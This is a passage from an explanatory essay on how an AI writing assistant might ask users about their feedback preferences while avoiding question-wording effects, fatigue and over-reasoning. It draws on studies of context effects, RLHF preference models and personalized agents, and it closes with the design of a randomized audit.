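|---|---|---|---|
| Backpacks | 68 | 36 points | −21 points |
| Holidays | 204 | 20 points | 3 points |
| Hotels | 105 | 24 points | −7 points |
| Hotels, own lists | 169 | 20 points | 3 points |

The effects are differences in the percentage of people who preferred a given option, and a negative number means the context shifted preferences opposite to the expected direction. The groups were small, so some of these reductions could be due to chance, but all four went in the same direction.

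The researchers' list may also have steered people. In the first hotel study, when only two hotels were offered, 55 percent of people without a list chose the favored hotel, compared with 82 percent of those who had read the list. The list mentioned several of that hotel's attractions, such as Jacuzzis and an outdoor grill. When people wrote their own lists, the figures were 56 percent without a list and 58 percent with one, so these lists reduced the effect of the third hotel without noticeably favoring either of the other two.

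An assistant could therefore ask the writer what she looks for in feedback before it mentions tone. This works only if she knows enough to answer, as the students did about hotels. Otherwise, the assistant could briefly explain that comments can be blunt or gentle, short or detailed, and can focus on structure or sentences.

There is some evidence that this kind of preparation improves predictions of real choices. In a 1980 study that Carlson and Bond describe, researchers surveyed high school students about colleges a year before they applied. Some first read a list of college features, thought about their preferences and made a practice choice. Their answers predicted their later applications better than other students' answers did.

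When the assistant does ask about tone, it should name both ends of the scale and randomly choose which comes first. It can also pair the question with two sample comments of equal length that identify the same problem and suggest the same solution. If the blunt sample were also more useful, the user's choice would show little about whether she prefers bluntness.

### Five questions for the draft

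Suppose the assistant may ask the writer five questions about her essay:

| Question | Her answer | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| What should this essay do, and when do you need it? | Get into a magazine, in three weeks | Puts structure first, since she has time to rewrite |
| Should comments be blunt or gentle, or would you like another option? | Blunt | Leans toward bluntness |
| Which of these two comments would you rather get? | The gentle one | Treats her preferred tone as uncertain |
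| You asked for blunt comments but picked a gentle one. Does it depend on something? | Blunt on structure, gentle on passages about her sister | Follows this for the current draft |
| Now that you have read the comments, were they too harsh, too soft or about right? | About right | Saves her answers with their questions and dates |

The third question pairs the abstract question with a concrete one. It also repeats the most important item in another form, as a small version of the four consistency checks. Her answers conflict, and the system needs to work out what that means.

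Take a population in which half of writers want bluntness. "Blunt" sounds brave, so 80 percent of those who want it choose the word, but so do 40 percent of those who don't. When they see samples, 75 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second pick the blunt one. After the writer says "blunt" and picks the gentle comment, the odds that she wants bluntness are

(0.8/0.4) × (0.25/0.75) = 2/3,

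or a probability of 40 percent. If the developer had missed the appeal of the word and assumed 20 percent instead of 40, the result would be 57 percent. The system's best guess about her tone therefore depends on an assumption it can't check from her two answers, so it shouldn't save either tone as her preference.

The conflict also makes another question more valuable. With the same 10 and 4 points as before, gentle comments would now be worth 7.6 points on average, so learning her preference for certain could add at most 2.4 points. If she had picked the blunt sample instead, the probability that she prefers blunt comments would be 86 percent. Certainty could then add only 0.9 points, and the assistant could skip the fourth question.

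Mousseau (2005), in *A general framework for constructive learning preference elicitation*, advises that the system tell the person about such a conflict and suggest a few ways to resolve it. It could first suggest the smallest change, or revising the oldest answer or the one she was least sure of. It can also leave the conflict unresolved and continue. Mousseau warns against treating every inconsistency as the person's error, because her view may be developing or the model may be unable to represent how she thinks. The model is the problem here, because a profile with a single number for bluntness can't record that she wants bluntness about structure and gentleness about her sister.

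The fourth question is risky because people can readily explain choices they never made. The assistant should let her answer in her own words before it suggests any explanation, and treat her answer as a guess to test. When it next comments on a family passage, it can offer a blunter version and see whether she uses it.

She might also skip the question. Mousseau suggests looking for conclusions that hold under every profile consistent with the person's answers. Here, under every such profile, the comments should start with structure and be honest about the weak middle section. The assistant can write them in a plain tone, with blunter and gentler versions one click away, and save both answers without drawing a conclusion from them.

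### Saving an answer without making it permanent

A profile entry that reads "prefers blunt feedback" omits most of what a later system would need to judge it. A better entry would record that on a certain date the user chose "blunt" over "gentle" when asked about feedback on a personal essay, then picked the gentler of two samples. If the developer later finds that the first question was slanted, the system can use these records to correct its estimate.

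Old answers should also count for less. Simon and colleagues note that people are often unsure of their preferences and change them even while deciding. One way to make an answer expire gradually is to shrink the exponent α from the work on robust experimental design as the answer ages:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^α, with α = 2^(−t/h).

Here t is the answer's age and h is the time it takes to lose half its weight. With a prior of 30 percent, a yes that multiplies the odds by 4 raises the probability to 63 percent at first. If h is three months, the probability falls to 46 percent after three months and 38 percent after six, and continues toward 30. The three-month value is made up, and the right one probably differs between preferences. An answer that depends on a deadline should stop counting once the deadline passes.

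The writer should be able to correct her profile too. Participants in the design study by Pommeranz and colleagues wanted to feel in charge of creating their profiles, and to see their interests, preferences and the resulting options together. They also liked starting from a suggested profile they could edit. For the writer, this could be a tone setting beside a sample comment that changes as she adjusts the setting.

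But an editable profile can still mislead her. The setting's starting point can anchor her choice, as in the experiments on coherent arbitrariness. She may also approve an entry because the assistant tells her she said it, as many people did when researchers altered their answers to political questions. It would be safer to have her choose between fresh samples before showing her the old entry.

### Changing people's answers to fit the model

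The steps so far are meant to adapt the system to the writer. A developer can also try to make people's answers fit the model that a learning system uses to interpret them, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

In one study, participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle in a simple game. Each move subtracted 1 point, each coin added 1, and reaching the goal added 50. To learn these values from people's choices, a system must assume something about how people choose. Under one model, people prefer the path that earned more points. Under another, they prefer the path with better decisions, measured by how little it gave up compared with ideal play. The two models can predict different choices when one path collects coins and the other makes better progress toward the goal.

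The researchers tried to move people toward one model or the other by displaying the relevant scores, by training them to calculate those scores, or by changing the question. Instead of the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

| Change | People per group | Closer to the points model? | Closer to the decision model? |
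|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed scores | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No clear change |
| New question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

The researchers suspect that learning to calculate the quality of decisions and then learning a new game tired people out. In another version of the game, where tunnels moved the vehicle to random places, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They meant this question to favor a third model, but the only significant shift was toward the decision model. Even careful designers can misjudge the effect of their wording. The analysis also left out "can't tell" answers, so it doesn't cover cases in which people couldn't judge which path they preferred.

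In most of the experiments, answers that fitted the model better also helped the system learn what was valuable in the game. But when people were trained in the same game to follow the points model, their answers fitted it much better and the system learned less well from them. The researchers attribute this to a problem with what the points model can identify. Whatever the cause, a better fit doesn't guarantee a more accurate picture of what people want.

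The researchers taught everyone the game's values before asking for preferences, so they could check whether the system had learned the right ones. The same check isn't possible for the writer, because there is no independent record of the writer's preferences to compare against.

Rewording a question can make a person's answers more accurate when she knows what she wants but is unsure what the question means. "Which comment do you prefer?" could mean the one she enjoyed more or the one that would help her revise. Asking "Which would help you more with the next draft?" removes that ambiguity. But if the assistant trains her to count the problems each comment identifies, she may start always choosing the comment that identifies the most. Her answers will then fit a model based on problem counts, whether or not she cared about that before.

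A developer could tell these cases apart by randomly assigning people to two groups and training one to judge comments by the number of problems they identify and the other by the clarity of their advice. If the system infers similar profiles from both groups' answers, and those profiles predict which comments people act on when they revise, the training has probably helped them express something they already wanted. If each group follows its own rule and the profiles diverge, the training has produced the agreement in their answers.

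Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting answers under several models, because each can add information. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket may still be a bad decision. The assistant could likewise ask the writer which comment she enjoyed and which would help her, and save the answers separately.

### Feedback before and after the comments

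The fifth question in the example comes after the writer has read the comments. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for holding a question back. In its method, PAHF, an agent keeps written notes about each user. When a request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, the agent asks before acting. If it then does the wrong thing, the user corrects it and it updates the notes.

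The researchers tested it on household and office tasks, such as fetching someone's favorite drink, and on online shopping. The agents started with no information about their users. They learned from feedback, then took a test without feedback. The users' preferences then changed, and the agents repeated both steps.

| Method | Household and office, first test | Household and office, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
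|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Asking first helped the agents avoid early mistakes. But once an agent that only asked beforehand had saved confident notes, it stopped detecting ambiguity and rarely asked again. After preferences changed on the household and office tasks, it did worse than an agent with no memory. Corrections fixed this because they arrived whether or not the agent detected any ambiguity.

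Liang and colleagues also derive a limit on the expected number of mistakes. If an agent does T tasks, a share γ of them are ambiguous, and preferences change K times, then mistakes grow no faster than

K + γT/mᵏ,

where k is the number of questions the agent asks before each ambiguous task and m is the number of possible answers to each. Take 100 tasks, of which 20 are ambiguous, with two changes in preference. If the agent asks two questions with three answers each, the expression comes to 2 + 20/9, or about 4. Without those questions it would be 22. These figures show how mistakes scale rather than predict an exact count.

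The formula assumes that each answer rules out most of the wrong possibilities, which isn't true when questions are slanted. It also assumes that one correction fixes the agent's error, but silent users don't offer corrections. The simulated users in PAHF's tests had assigned preferences, and they objected when the agent got something wrong. A real writer may get used to blunt comments, blame herself for disliking them or close the window. The results therefore support asking again after the response, but they don't show that people's corrections are free of question effects.

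PAHF would also need to keep its old notes, which it now replaces with rewritten versions when similar feedback arrives. If the writer says "gentler, please", the system should keep her earlier request too, because it may later need to work out whether she changed her mind or was only nervous that night.

### Fatigue and delay

Every extra question makes the writer wait longer for comments on her essay. The assistant can shorten the wait by commenting on the middle section first and asking about tone afterwards. But those comments have a tone too, and she may judge everything else against it.

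Some of the building code's remedies are tiring. Pommeranz and colleagues cite a study by Aloysius and colleagues in which people were less willing to accept decision software that forced them to make explicit trade-offs. Participants found the software more effortful and felt more conflicted, so they thought it was less accurate, though this doesn't show that their decisions were worse. The finding suggests that an assistant should ask for a trade-off only where one matters, such as whether the writer would accept slower comments in exchange for more detail.

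Fatigue can also increase the question effects that the procedure is meant to reduce. Pilli and Nallur found that a demanding conversation with a chatbot strengthened some biases in people's next decisions. Five thoughtful questions could therefore produce a worse profile than two, and only a test with real users would show how many to ask.

### When thinking about reasons makes choices worse

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler raised a deeper objection in *Thinking Too Much* (1991). They asked students to rate five strawberry jams. Students who only tasted the jams gave ratings that agreed fairly well with those of food experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. The correlation was only 0.11 for students who first analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam. In another experiment, students who analyzed their reasons chose college courses less in line with expert advice.

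Wilson and Schooler argue that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, which may not be the ones that matter most to them. A writer might say she wants "constructive criticism" because the phrase is familiar, then ask for comments she doesn't enjoy or use.

People can disagree with an expert about jam without being wrong, because tastes differ. A 1993 experiment by Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem by letting people choose a poster to take home and later asking how satisfied they were with it. Those who had analyzed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied a few weeks later.

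Some psychologists went further and proposed that people make better complex choices when a distraction keeps them from thinking consciously. In 2015 Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested this in a large replication with 399 participants and found no advantage. Their result is a reason to doubt the broader advice to think less, but it doesn't refute Wilson and Schooler, because the study didn't repeat the jam experiment.

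The students who listed hotel features in Carlson and Bond's study also thought before choosing, and their choices became less sensitive to context. This may be because they listed what might matter without having to justify a preference. The study didn't follow them afterwards, so their more stable choices may not have been more satisfying. For now, the assistant should have the writer choose between samples before asking her to explain anything, and should not require an explanation when her answers agree.

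### A randomized audit

Developers can randomly assign new users to different versions of the questions and compare the results, rather than rely only on research on jam and hotels. For example, half could state their aims before their preferred tone, and the other half could do the reverse. Within each half, some would set a slider and others would compare samples.

The audit would need about 16/d² people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between them, at the 5 percent significance level. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, that is 400 people per group. A developer can use the same 800 people to test both order and format, because each person belongs to one order group and one format group.

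The first thing to measure is how far the profiles diverge. Suppose the average bluntness score is 7.1 for people who use the slider and 5.6 for people who compare samples, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. Because the assignment is random, the 1.5-point difference comes from the format.

The developer also has to measure how much the assistant's responses diverge, because a difference in profiles may affect them a little or a lot. If the assistant writes bluntly whenever the score is above 6, and the scores follow a bell curve, 71 percent of slider users will get blunt comments, compared with 42 percent of the others. At least 29 in every 100 writers would then get a different tone because of the format. If the assistant hardly uses the score, the same difference would barely matter. Readers who don't know which profile produced which comments could check this by rating comments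 that the assistant wrote on the same draft from different users' profiles.

Finally, the developer needs to know which responses people endorse weeks later. Each writer could choose among three unlabelled comments on a new draft: one based on her saved profile, one based on that profile shifted by 1.5 points to match the other format, and one based on the default for all users.

| What people choose after a month | Likely explanation |
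|---|---|
| Both groups favor the scores from comparing samples | The slider pushed people too far toward bluntness |
| Each group favors its own scores | Early answers changed people's tastes, or they got used to the comments |
| Both groups favor the default | The questions made the responses worse |

The assistant could separate the two explanations in the second row by ignoring the answers of a random half of each group until the final test, as in the earlier test of saved profiles. The analysis should also include everyone who started, because impatient people may abandon the longer version, leaving a group that differs from the others for reasons unrelated to the questions.

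All the versions could still share a bias, such as making people think about tone when they otherwise wouldn't. One more randomly assigned group should therefore get no questions. The assistant would start them on the default and adjust only when they asked for something different. If a month later they were as happy with their comments as the people who had answered questions, the developer could drop the questions about tone.
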